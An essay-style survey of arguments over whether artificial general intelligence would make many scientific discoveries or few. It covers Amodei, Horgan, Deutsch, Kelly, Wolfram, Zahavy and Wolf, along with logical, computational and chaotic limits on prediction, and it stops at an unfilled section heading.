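# Would artificial general intelligence discover everything, or little that is new?

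## The two positions and what divides them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as a typical person. Superintelligence means one that outperforms large groups of human experts at nearly every task. One hope for both is scientific discovery, including new cures, materials, theorems, and perhaps a deeper theory of physics. Even people who assume that someone will build such a system disagree about how much it would discover.

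James Manyika (2026) traces the hope that AI will make discoveries back to Logic Theorist, a program that proved thirty-eight theorems from the *Principia Mathematica* in 1956. His *Introductory Notes*, the opening essay of an issue of the journal *Dædalus*, follows that hope through DENDRAL, a 1965 project that worked out molecular structures from mass-spectrometer data, to AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Each of these did one kind of task. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are much less specialised, and researchers now combine several of them into systems that read the literature, propose hypotheses, design experiments and criticise the results. Petr Jedlička (2026) argues in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist working with such a system may have little left to do beyond setting the objective, prompting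 and supervising.

Optimists expect AGI to find most of what can be discovered, and soon, while sceptics expect it to add little major new knowledge. Even people close to the technology disagree about its prospects. Manyika compares the views of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, who holds that present methods will master the causal mechanisms of biology with enough scale and data; Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who thinks scaling is bringing diminishing returns; and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thinks language models have circuitry but no concepts. They disagree mostly about how to reach AGI, and two people who agree about that can still disagree about what an AGI would discover.

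### Two extremes, and a separate quarrel about creativity

Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) states the range of positions most clearly. At one end is the view that superior intelligence will build on itself and solve every scientific, engineering and operational problem within seconds or days. At the other is the view that better-than-human intelligence will add very little, because technological progress has already saturated or because real-world data and social factors determine how fast it moves.

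Amodei thinks both positions are false. He argues that transformation would not be instant because building hardware and running biological experiments take time. AI probably will help to build better AI, he writes, but factors other than intelligence will eventually limit what this self-improvement achieves. He also rejects the view that intelligence adds little, because he can think of hundreds of scientific and social problems on which a large group of very able people would make drastically faster progress, especially if they could direct work in the physical world as well as analyse data.

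The two replies are not equally strong. Anyone can check that cells grow at their own speed, but the claim about hundreds of problems is Amodei's own judgement, and his company sells the technology. He does argue the case at length for biology, where he guesses that 50 to 100 years of progress could happen in 5 to 10. A footnote credits the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matt Yglesias with raising the low extreme as a serious concern, while doubting that either fully holds it. Cowen's blog, Marginal Revolution, reproduced the essay's central passage in *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024). Amodei's own position lies between the extremes and varies by task and field.

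In 2026 the chemist and writer Ashutosh Jogalekar described another pair of camps, one that thinks machines can be creative and one that thinks they cannot, and he examined the question through cases from the history of science. This is a different dispute from Amodei's, and people who believe in machine creativity need not expect everything at once. Amodei counts creativity as part of intelligence, along with reasoning, learning and planning, so he assumes that the machine he asks about is creative. He leaves open how fast its ideas would turn into results. Someone in Jogalekar's doubting camp would reject that assumption and never reach the question of speed. Even someone who grants machines unlimited creativity may expect a cancer drug to take years, because researchers have to follow the patients in a trial for that long.

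### How high the bar stands

Some of the disagreement comes from people picturing different machines. Amodei finds the term AGI imprecise and loaded with hype, so he writes of "powerful AI" instead. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has every tool that a person working remotely has, and can work alone on a task for days or weeks. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment through a computer and give instructions to people. Its owners can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or together. He sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on AI's dangers, repeats the definition unchanged.

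Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind set a far lower bar for AGI. *From AGI to ASI* uses the term for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is far above that level. The paper's rough yardstick is that an ASI would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and would do so in a tenth of the time or less.

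The median person has never made a scientific discovery, so a sceptic who says that AGI would find nothing important may be right about one copy of a system that only just meets the Google DeepMind bar. An optimist who has Amodei's country of geniuses in mind does not contradict the sceptic. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already exceed people at many tasks while failing at others, so the first system to reach the median at every task would be far above it at some. They add that software is easy to copy, and they find it hard to deny that millions or billions of human-level systems, running orders of magnitude faster than people, would amount to a superintelligence. It is not obvious, though, that many ordinary thinkers add up to a great one, and Genewein and colleagues leave open whether a collective of near-identical models could gain what human groups gain from having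 different specialists.

A million copies of Amodei's powerful AI, running at ten times human speed, would do ten million person-years of thinking in a calendar year. The group used as the yardstick for superintelligence has some hundreds of thousands of person-years in all. Amodei's system would therefore exceed the yardstick many times over in quantity of thought, provided that its copies cooperate well and that thought is what the problem needs. Much of the sceptical case is about the second condition.

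### Three reasons for expecting little

Sceptics give at least three reasons, and writers on both sides often run them together.

One position is that AGI could not originate ideas. A machine that learns from human writing learns human concepts, and on this view it can only recombine them. Genewein and colleagues discuss a version they call the abstraction barrier, which they treat as a hypothesis to investigate and do not endorse. Alexander Lerchner, one of the group, formulated it as the claim that computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts, because that takes an agent with experience to connect symbols to physical reality. Jedlička comes close to rejecting this view, holding that human researchers no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creativity behind a discovery.

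Another is that AGI would have to wait on the physical and social world. In *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly gives that name to the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He argues that no mind could work out how a cell ages by reading everything biologists have published, because the necessary data do not exist yet and experiments on living things take days, months or years. The claim also covers social steps, such as clinical trials and changes in law or habit, which take time too.

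Kelly mocks a scenario in which a new superintelligence solves protein folding for artificial proteins in a few hours, orders some proteins by email and has working nanotechnology within days. AlphaFold has since predicted the structures of more than two hundred million proteins, but this did not quickly lead to working nanotechnology. That fits his argument, though it is a weak test because AlphaFold only predicts structures and cannot order proteins as the imagined superintelligence does.

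Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, takes the opposite view of data in *That Alien Message* (2008). He claims that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity among its hypotheses by the third frame. He and Kelly are closer than they first seem, because having a theory as a hypothesis falls short of knowing that it is true, and because Yudkowsky's example depends on the laws of physics being fairly simple, which nobody says of a cell. The crux of their remaining disagreement is how much an ideal reasoner could learn from data that people already have.

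The last reason is that little is left to find. Its best-known advocate is the science journalist John Horgan, who argued in *The End of Science* that the great age of fundamental discovery is over. In *Epstein and The End of “Pure” Science*, he writes that genuine progress has stalled while hype has surged. He asks whether the rise of AI demolishes his thesis, and classes AI as an advance in applied science. He also published second thoughts in *My Doubts about The End of Science*, where he reports that several philosophers of science in an audience suggested that new technology, including AI, might solve problems too hard for people, such as unifying physics. An optimist can also conclude that little is left to find. In *The End of Physics?*, Horgan (2025) recalls that Stephen Hawking suggested in 1981 that physicists might complete their final theory by 1999.

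A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the others. Kelly insists that a super-intelligent machine would have to wait for experiments, but in the same essay he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask. He also hopes that it would speed up discovery significantly, which puts him well short of the extreme that Amodei describes. The claims are even in tension with one another. If hardly any fundamental concepts remain, it matters little whether a machine could form one, and the argument about experiments assumes that there are still discoveries worth waiting for. The claims also call for different remedies. More laboratories would help if experiments are the obstacle, but not if the machine cannot form a new idea. A single clear case of a machine originating an important concept would refute the claim that machines cannot, but it would not affect Kelly's argument about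 experiments.

The word "left" also causes some confusion, because saying that discoveries are running out is a stronger claim than saying that each one takes more effort than the last. Genewein and colleagues take the rising effort seriously, at least for research on AI itself, but suspect that it may slow progress only slightly if artificial researchers can be multiplied cheaply. Adding researchers would not help, however, in a field with nothing more to find.

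### What counts as a discovery

Both sides use the word "discovery" for different kinds of achievement. Some discoveries solve a posed problem, meaning a question that people have already stated, with an agreed test for a correct answer. For example, after the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed in 1972 that a protein's amino-acid sequence fully determines its shape, biologists still had to compute the shape, and they could check any prediction against a measured structure. Other discoveries are new empirical facts, such as what comes out of a particle collision or whether a drug prolongs life in mice, and finding them requires observation or experiment. The rarest discoveries are new concepts that change which questions a field can ask, such as natural selection or curved spacetime.

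The three kinds of result overlap. A reliable prediction can replace a measurement, and a tool such as gene editing draws on all three, because somebody has to see that part of a bacterial immune system could serve another purpose, solve a string of technical problems, and show that the tool works in living cells. The kind of result also doesn't determine its importance, since an answer to a well-chosen posed problem can be worth more than a minor new concept. Pushmeet Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, describes how he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind aim AI at "root node" bottlenecks, obstacles that hold up a great deal of other work. Still, an optimist who lists solved problems and a sceptic who asks for the machine equivalent of Darwin are discussing different kinds of result, and both may be right about their own examples.

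A discovery first requires something to find that some intelligence could reach. A person or machine must then choose a question, form an idea that might answer it, and work that idea out by proof, calculation or design. An idea about the physical world also needs an experiment, and often a long sequence of them in which each depends on the one before. Other people then have to check the result, understand it and put it to use. Researchers return to these steps many times, and mathematics mostly needs no experiments, but each sceptical claim is about a particular part of the process. Horgan's is about what there is to find, Lerchner's is about forming ideas, and Kelly's is about experiment. None of them gives a reason to expect AGI to fail at working out an idea that somebody has already stated precisely.

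### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei reasons about this using the economic concept of marginal returns. An air force needs planes and pilots, and if it has run out of planes, hiring more pilots does little good. In the simplest version, an air force with *P* planes and *L* pilots can put min(*P*, *L*) aircraft in the sky. With 100 planes and 60 pilots, one more pilot means one more aircraft. With 100 of each, another pilot adds nothing, although every aircraft still needs a pilot. The marginal return to intelligence is how much more progress a task yields when someone adds more or better thinking and keeps all else fixed.

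Amodei lists five factors that can limit what intelligence achieves: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, intrinsic complexity, constraints from humans, and physical laws. In particle physics, one of his examples, theorists are ingenious and have plenty of theories but lack the accelerator data to choose among them. He doubts that superintelligent theorists would do drastically better with the existing data, though they might help to build a bigger accelerator sooner. He therefore expects these factors to limit intelligence heavily at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them, except where physical laws prevent it.

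At his two extremes, people who expect everything at once assume that the return to added intelligence stays high on every task, however much is already at work, while people who expect almost nothing assume that the return is near zero today. That return differs between fields and changes over time. People who claim that machines cannot originate ideas disagree about something else, because they deny that the added machines can do the work of discovery at all.

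### Who holds what

| Position | Holder | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, almost at once | Ray Kurzweil and Vernor Vinge, as Kelly reports them | Smarter AI produces still smarter AI, which quickly solves all technical problems |
| Very little data is enough | Yudkowsky | Three frames of a falling apple would suggest general relativity as a hypothesis |
| Much faster, within limits | Amodei | Intelligence speeds up research greatly but unevenly, and other factors then set the pace |
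| Machines already contribute ideas | Jedlička | People no longer necessarily supply the main knowledge and creativity |
| Machines cannot originate ideas | Lerchner, in Genewein and colleagues | Computation alone cannot discover new basic concepts |
| Machines must wait on the world | Kelly | Thinking cannot replace experiments, which take calendar time |
| Little is left to find | Horgan | The great age of fundamental discovery is over |
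| More intelligence adds little | Cowen and Yglesias, who raise it without fully holding it, according to Amodei | Progress has saturated, or data and society limit its rate |

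## How much is left to discover, and what no intelligence could find

### Laws, technologies and facts

Discovering everything could mean finding all the fundamental laws of nature, all the technologies those laws permit, or all the facts there are. Of these, only the list of laws might ever be complete. If nature has a bottom level with a fixed set of rules, as physicists who hoped for a final theory believed, a finite amount of work could find those rules. But nobody could be certain that the list was complete, because a theory that fits every observation so far may still fail the next one.

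The list of possible technologies is far too long for anyone to finish. A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of twenty kinds, so there are 20^100, or about 10^130, possible proteins just 100 amino acids long. The observable universe contains only around 10^80 atoms, so no civilisation could make all these proteins or even write them down. Engineers can still finish particular lines of work. Thermodynamics sets a maximum efficiency for an engine running between two given temperatures, and an engine very close to that maximum would have little efficiency left to gain.

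No intelligence could list every fact. There are infinitely many truths about whole numbers alone, many past events left no trace, and a full record of the universe would have to fit inside part of it. "Most" of what can be discovered is therefore not a clearly defined fraction. It would be more useful to ask whether artificial general intelligence could discover most of what people now want to know or know how to do.

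### Horgan's case that the largest discoveries are behind us

Horgan's thesis is about the laws of nature and leaves out most technology. In *Why I Think Science Is Ending*, he argues that the greatest barrier to progress in pure science, which seeks to understand nature for its own sake, is its past success. Researchers have mapped matter from quarks to galaxies and pieced together a history from the big bang to human beings. He thinks this picture is essentially true and will be as viable in 1,000 years as it is today. In his view, later scientists will fill in details, such as how a particular mutation triggers breast cancer, or put the knowledge to use. He explained in a Flux interview, *Science was always threatened by human limits* (2026), that he left applied science out of the thesis because he thought it hard to predict. A cure for cancer would therefore not refute him, although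 he also doubts that AI will produce one.

Horgan adds that science will never explain where the universe came from, how life began or how matter produces consciousness. He argues that scientists who pursue such questions end up doing "ironic science", speculation that no experiment can test. His main example is string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. He says a machine that could probe that scale directly would need to be 1,000 light years around. In 2002 Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku $1,000 that nobody would win a Nobel Prize for a unified theory by 2020, and Horgan won. The outcome is good evidence that physicists had no tested unified theory in those years, but it cannot show that none exists.

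In Backreaction's *Book review* (2018), the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder separates two reasons why discovery might stop: people may have found everything there is to find, or their minds may not be good enough to go further. A machine with a better mind would overcome only the second. Horgan thinks greater intelligence would not help with the deepest question. His book ends with a superintelligent machine that grows more baffled by its own existence as its intelligence increases. He says a drug trip partly inspired this ending, which illustrates his view but is not evidence for it.

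According to *A Talk by John Horgan*, nine in ten listeners reply that physicists also thought their field was complete a century ago, just before relativity and quantum theory. That precedent shows that a field can look complete when it isn't, but not that another revolution will follow. There is also some reason to expect the next revolution to change less. Relativity and quantum theory had to reproduce Newton's answers for cannonballs and planets, which experiments had already confirmed. A successor to today's theories must likewise agree with them wherever tests have confirmed them.

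In *A conversation with Claude*, an exchange with Anthropic's chatbot published in his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith concludes that new fundamental physics would probably be useless for technology because it would matter only at energies people cannot reach. But quantum mechanics was also an addition to Newton's physics, and it led to the transistor. Smith's conclusion therefore depends on the new physics being confined to those energies.

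Horgan has also questioned his own premise. After studying the mathematics of quantum mechanics, he wrote in 2023 that physics had come to look like a house of cards, because experts cannot agree on what the theory implies about matter, space or time. A theory can predict experiments very well and still be wrong about what exists, in which case scientists may need to revise their basic account of reality. In the 2026 interview he still refused to retract his thesis and said he had not been pessimistic enough. One of his reasons is that theories of consciousness have multiplied since the 1990s, when the field seemed to be converging. That is weak evidence that the problem has no solution, since a young field may go through many bad theories before it finds a good one.

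### Deutsch's case that explanation has no end

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, takes the opposite view in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He argues that only the laws of physics constrain people, and that these laws set no upper limit on what people can understand or achieve. Knowledge grows when someone proposes an explanation, others criticise and test it, and a better one replaces it. Any explanation may contain mistakes, so this process never has to stop. In an interview with Horgan, *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, he rejected the idea of a final theory and guessed that deeper theories will always reveal deeper problems.

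Deutsch also argues that a complete physics would leave most things unexplained. Horgan (2025), in *The Infinite Optimism of David Deutsch*, finds this argument compelling. Minds and ideas, for example, arise from small-scale processes but can be understood only in their own terms. Someone who knew every law governing particles would still have to work out why an economy slumps or how an embryo forms. This argument holds even if Horgan is right that the fundamental laws are mostly known.

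Horgan replies that physics has stalled because taxpayers and politicians have become reluctant to pay for the enormous accelerators that might take physicists beyond current theories, not because physicists lack a can-do spirit. Deutsch's reasoning also has a gap, because an endless series of corrections can still add up to little. The sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, for example, has infinitely many terms but never exceeds 1. Deutsch and Horgan could therefore both be right if explanation never ends but nothing as important as natural selection remains to be found. Neither has a way to measure how important the undiscovered ideas are.

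Deutsch's other main claim is that people are "universal explainers", so whatever one such explainer can understand, another can too. Computers have a similar universality, which Alan Turing described in 1936: a single machine could carry out any computation that any other computer could, given the right program and enough time and memory. An essay published by the Oxford Martin School argues that this universality follows from the known laws of physics, and that calling the mind a program is therefore more than a metaphor. If Deutsch is right, an AGI might reach an explanation much sooner than people would, but it could never find one permanently beyond them.

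A commenter in an online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, objects that a truly universal machine needs infinite memory, which neither brains nor computers have. Finite memory limits the theories a mind can entertain, and an AI's limit might be higher. But people can raise their own limit with paper, libraries and computers, so the size of one person's memory does not by itself set the limit. Time is harder to get around, because a person who would need a million years to follow an argument will never do so, even if they could in principle. Even if Deutsch is right about what people could eventually understand, his claim implies little about what they will understand in the next century.

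### Regularities too complex for people

Smith thinks AI may discover things that people could not have found by themselves. He says human science works by compression. A law such as the conservation of momentum fits into a short formula that one person can easily teach another. He thinks nature may also contain "Cloud Laws", patterns that are stable and useful but too complex for anyone to write down or even notice.

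His best example is language. Nobody has written down simple laws for producing human speech, yet large statistical models learned to produce it from examples. He suggests that topological materials, some of which conduct electricity on the surface but insulate inside, may have similar patterns. The link between a material's chemistry and this behaviour may be too complicated for people to work out unaided.

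If Smith is right, Horgan could be correct that nearly all the great simple laws have been found, even though most of the complex regularities have not. Smith is unsure how useful those regularities would be. Many may be so fragile that they add little to what the simple laws already allow, and he speculates that AI might only double the power of natural science while doing much more for the study of societies. He admits that "double" is vague, and he has no measurement to support it. Language may also be an unusually favourable case, because the models could learn from the enormous amount of text people had already written.

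Smith expects that people may never understand some of these patterns, just as a dog will never understand quantum mechanics. Deutsch would presumably disagree. According to Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, he thinks the main purpose of science is understanding, ahead of power or prediction. By that standard, a discovery is incomplete if a model can predict the patterns but not explain them.

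### Logic and computational hardness

Some questions are beyond any intelligence. Genewein and colleagues argue that a superintelligence would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and list six kinds of limit: physical law, the pace of events in real time, the difficulty of rearranging matter, incomplete or imprecise observation, computational complexity, and logic.

Turing and the mathematician Kurt Gödel established the logical limits. Suppose someone had written a tester, a program that could correctly report whether any program would ever stop when run on a given input. A programmer could then use the tester to build another program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program, uses the tester to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text, and then does the opposite, running for ever if the report is "stops" and stopping if the report is "runs for ever".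 If Contrary is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the tester reports about it. The report is therefore false, so no such tester can exist.

Gödel had shown in 1931 that for any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Turing's argument gives a quick way to see why. If such a set of true axioms settled whether each program stops, a computer could find the answer for any program by going through all possible proofs, shortest first. Turing showed that no computer can do this for every program.

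These results apply to any AI that runs on a computer, however intelligent it is. They rule out a single method that works in every case, but programmers often prove that a particular program stops. Mathematicians can also settle an undecidable statement by adopting a new axiom, though others may dispute the axiom.

Computational hardness concerns questions that a computer could answer given enough time. A chemist looking for the best mixture of *n* possible ingredients, each either included or left out, has 2^*n* mixtures to choose from. If a computer can check every mixture of 60 ingredients in a day, one that runs a million times faster could handle only about 80 ingredients, because 2^20 is roughly a million. Physical law makes the largest searches hopeless. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3 × 10^-21 joules, a minimum called Landauer's principle. A computer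 that erased one bit for each mixture of 200 ingredients would use the Sun's entire output for about 380,000 years. A reversible computer could in principle avoid much of that energy use, but it would still have 2^200 mixtures to check.

This kind of search is unnecessary if a shortcut exists. Computer scientists have not proved whether every problem whose answers are quick to check is also quick to solve, a question known as P versus NP. Most of them believe that some are not. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is that one standard logic puzzle takes exponentially long to solve in the worst case. Genewein and colleagues mention that AI systems have produced "candidate refutations" of this hypothesis. These are only claims until other people have checked them, but some of the supposed limits are conjectures that an AI might overturn.

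The essayist Gwern rejects the argument that computational hardness will keep the effects of AI small, because it neglects the conditions under which the hardness theorems hold. Many of these theorems describe the worst case. Also, a chemist can usually manage with a very good mixture and does not need proof that it is the best one.

### Irreducibility and Hassabis's conjecture

A scientist who knows exactly how a system works may still be unable to predict it quickly. Astronomers can calculate a planet's position many years ahead without working through every day in between. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram argues that many systems allow no such shortcut, a property he calls computational irreducibility. His favourite examples are cellular automata, rows of coloured cells in which a simple rule uses the colours of each cell and its neighbours to set that cell's colour in the next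 row. Some rules produce patterns so complicated that the only known way to find a distant row is to compute all the rows before it.

Wolfram starts from the idea that everything that happens is a computation. He proposes that the computations in most complex systems are equally sophisticated, so no brain or AI can systematically work out their results faster than the systems themselves do. He has not proved this general principle for nature as a whole. He adds that every system that is irreducible in this way contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and he thinks science mostly works in these pockets. AI may help people find more of them. He concludes that AI will never completely solve science and that there will always be more to discover, which puts him closer to Deutsch than to Horgan.

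He also tested a neural network on one automaton. He trained it on 32 million examples and then had it continue patterns 64 cells wide for 64 steps. It did well where the behaviour was simple, but was often only vaguely right where it was complicated. The network had about 800,000 parameters, far fewer than current models have, so its failure does not show that a larger one would fail and cannot be used to support the argument for irreducibility.

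Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is more hopeful about nature. In his Nobel lecture of December 2024, he conjectured that a learning algorithm running on a classical (non-quantum) computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature. He argues that natural things have survived some process of selection, such as evolution for living things, which gives them a structure an algorithm can learn. Proteins are his strongest example. A chain of amino acids could fold in too many ways to try them all, yet AlphaFold can predict its folded shape by learning from measured structures.

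Wolfram's experiment does not refute the conjecture, since no process of selection had shaped the rows he fed to the network. Some quantum systems may be a better test. Many physicists expect that no ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently, and if none can efficiently learn their patterns either, the conjecture is false as it stands. The conjecture also does not precisely define a natural pattern, so a defender could dismiss each failure by saying the pattern was not natural. AlphaFold's success shows that the conjecture holds for one important class of problems, but how far it extends is unknown.

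### Chaos and the price of a longer forecast

Genewein and colleagues include imprecise measurement among their limits, and in chaotic systems such as the weather it has severe effects. In these systems small errors grow exponentially. If the initial error is δ and errors grow at rate λ, then after a time *t* the error is δe^(λ*t*). The forecast fails when this reaches Δ, the largest error that the forecaster can tolerate. Setting δe^(λ*T*) = Δ and solving for *T* gives the length of a useful forecast:

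T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

An instrument ten times as precise divides δ by ten, which adds (ln 10)/λ, or about 2.3/λ, to *T*. The gain is the same however precise the original instrument was. Suppose errors in a weather forecast double every two days, so that λ is about 0.35 per day. Each tenfold improvement then adds 6.6 days.

| Initial error as a share of the tolerated error | Length of useful forecast |
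|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 27 days |
| 1 in 100 million | 53 days |
| 1 in 10^55 | 1 year |

No instrument could reach the precision in the last row. The real atmosphere is probably even harder to predict, because errors in small eddies grow faster than errors in large weather systems, so each further gain in precision extends the forecast by less. A superintelligence would still face this limit, since the formula already assumes a perfect model of the weather. It could improve the data, and Horgan credits better data more than better computer models for the rise in forecasting accuracy over recent decades. It could also predict averages, just as a forecaster who cannot tell whether it will rain in London on a given day next July can still be confident that July will be warmer than January.

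### What the limits leave open

These limits mean that no intelligence could decide every mathematical statement, find the best answer to every large search problem, or predict the weather on each day of the next century. AGI therefore could not discover literally everything, but the limits don't show that it would discover little. The logical and complexity results apply to methods that must work in every case, and the chaos formula applies to exact forecasts over long periods. A doctor needs only one treatment that works well enough, and people have found many such treatments under the same limits.

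Genewein and colleagues concede that their list of limits does not make it easy to predict whether a superintelligence could cure ageing, simulate a whole human brain or restore the pre-industrial climate. Proving that ageing is incurable would require showing that every possible treatment runs into one of these limits, and nobody has come close. But the lack of such a proof is not evidence that a cure exists. We can easily calculate how many proteins are possible, but nobody knows how many of them would make useful medicines.

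## Whether a machine can form new concepts and choose its own questions

AI systems now answer many precisely stated questions very well, and have solved some open problems in mathematics. Discovery can also require choosing a question worth asking or forming a concept that nobody has supplied, and several AI researchers think present systems cannot do either.

Engineers first train a large language model by adjusting its parameters, billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next word in human writing as well as it can. They then train it further to give answers that people like or that pass some test. Its concepts therefore come mostly from people, so sceptics expect it only to recombine them.

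### Zahavy's argument from general relativity

In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind argues that a language model with the knowledge available to Albert Einstein could not have invented general relativity, the theory that gravity is a curvature of space and time.

He relies on three kinds of inference that the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce distinguished and illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule to a case. If all the beans in the bag are white and this handful came from the bag, the handful must be white. Induction infers a rule from many cases, as when someone draws many handfuls, finds only white beans and concludes that the whole bag is white. Abduction proposes an explanation for a puzzling result, as when someone finds white beans on a table next to a bag of white beans and guesses that they came from the bag. Only deduction guarantees a true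 conclusion from true premises.

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, so he thinks their remaining weakness is abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* describes the two kinds of abduction he distinguishes. Ordinary abduction means picking the most plausible explanation from known candidates, as a doctor does when matching symptoms to a disease, and Zahavy grants that language models can do this. Manipulative abduction means inventing a cause that no existing text describes, by acting on a mental model of the situation and seeing what happens.

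He argues that induction could not have produced general relativity because Einstein had almost no failed predictions to learn from. In Newton's physics, inertial mass measures how hard a body is to accelerate, and gravitational mass measures how strongly gravity pulls it. All bodies fall at the same rate only if the two are equal, and experiments had confirmed their equality to about one part in a billion. Newton's laws also predicted the planets' motions extremely well. The one known anomaly was that Mercury's orbit turned faster than predicted, by about a hundredth of a degree per century. Astronomers attributed this to an unseen planet, which they named Vulcan.

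The formula for learning from error shows why this matters. Suppose a system predicts *p* where the measured value is *o*, and its error score is E = (p − o)². Training changes each parameter θ in proportion to the slope of that score:

dE/dθ = 2(p − o) × dp/dθ

When *p* almost equals *o*, the slope is almost zero, so training barely changes the parameters. Training would have done very little to move a system that had learned Newton's theory towards a different one.

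Zahavy answers the objection that Einstein wanted a simpler theory, not smaller errors, by arguing that general relativity looks simple only in retrospect. Computer scientists can measure simplicity by description length, the number of bits needed to state a theory plus the number needed to record whatever it fails to predict. Adding the planet Vulcan to Newton's theory takes a few extra numbers, while curved spacetime requires a new geometry before it explains anything. A program that accepted only changes that immediately shortened the description would therefore have added Vulcan.

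He concedes that deduction could do much more, though it cannot supply the assumptions it starts from. A model could plausibly notice that Maxwell's equations for electricity and magnetism, which give light a fixed speed, conflict with Newton's absolute time. Given Einstein's physical assumptions, it could plausibly derive his final equations, perhaps sooner than Einstein did. In 1913 Einstein and his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, had nearly the right expression for curvature. They rejected it because they wrongly believed it did not reduce to Newton's law for weak, unchanging gravity, which delayed the theory by two years.

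In 1907, it struck Einstein that a person falling from a roof would feel no gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed box accelerating through empty space. When the physicist lets go of several objects, the floor reaches them all at the same time, just as if they had fallen. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same. Zahavy argues that Einstein reached this idea by simulating bodily sensations, and quotes his remark that words seemed to play no role in his thinking. A language model has no such sensations. Zahavy proposes giving an AI agent a world model, a learned simulation in which it can intervene, for instance by cutting a lift's cable and seeing what happens.

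His argument about error is weaker than it seems. Einstein faced no crisis of failed predictions, but Newton's theory left the equality of inertial and gravitational mass as an unexplained coincidence. It also conflicted with the newer theory of fields, because Newton's gravity acts instantly at a distance. Both problems were already in print. A researcher can ask a language model to look for coincidences and contradictions, regardless of the kind of error it was trained to reduce.

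The argument about the body shows at most how one physicist found his idea, not that there was no other way to find it, and everyone who has fallen has had the relevant sensation. Zahavy also limits his proposal to the physical sciences. Since a system with a world model would still be an AI, his argument counts against language models and not against AGI in general. Even for language models, researchers have no settled measure of abduction. Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026), in *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, describe this ability as poorly understood and introduce a test of it called Elenchos. Judging by their title, they agree with Zahavy about current models.

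### Good answers and good questions

Thomas Wolf's *The Einstein AI model* is more about questions than axioms. Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, wrote the essay in reply to Amodei's forecast of a century of progress in a decade. He expects "a country of yes-men on servers" if current trends continue. He writes that he had always been a top student who could predict exam questions, but was a mediocre researcher because he found it hard to question what he had learned. In his view, even the hardest tests for AI are still exams with known answers, while Copernicus had to contradict nearly everything he had read.

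Wolf applies the same standard to move 37, a surprising move Google DeepMind's AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. He calls it an excellent answer to a question already defined by the rules of Go, and says that a breakthrough on Einstein's level would be more like inventing Go. He expected AI to soon produce a formal proof more elegant than the best human ones, so the mathematical successes since then don't refute him.

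One of Wolf's examples weakens his case. He says that biologists had known CRISPR as a bacterial immune system for 25 years before Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier proposed using it to edit genes. But biologists only noticed the odd DNA sequences in 1987, and they didn't show that the sequences provide immunity until 2007, five years before that proposal. The new use followed quickly once people understood the mechanism. A machine could also search systematically for ways to match known mechanisms to known needs. Wolf's complaint about yes-men is about how companies train their assistants, and they could train a scientific system differently.

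Richard Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. He argues that a system trained by supervised learning cannot discover anything, because it learns by copying correct answers that somebody must already have. He makes an exception for systems that search through possibilities and test them, since testing can identify an answer that nobody supplied.

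AlphaZero, another Google DeepMind program, is the best example of such an exception. It started with only the rules of chess, played millions of games against itself, and was better than any human within a day. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes how Schut and colleagues searched its neural network for chess concepts that human players did not have, then taught some to four top grandmasters. These concepts refute the claim that no machine can form a new concept, though only for a game with fixed rules and a clear winner.

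Science, unlike chess, has no score for judging ideas. In *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, an essay in the magazine Asimov Press, Alvin Djajadikerta points out that chess has simple rules and very complicated winning strategies, while a winning scientific theory can be as simple as the two postulates of special relativity. The hard part is recognising such a theory. Hendrik Lorentz explained the known measurements of light about as well as Einstein did, while keeping the ether, the invisible medium that supposedly carried light. Einstein's theory proved better because of its later consequences, including the equivalence of mass and energy. Simplicity alone is not a reliable guide either, since J. J. Thomson's simple picture of the atom as a positive sphere dotted with electrons turned out to be wrong.

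### Hypernormal science

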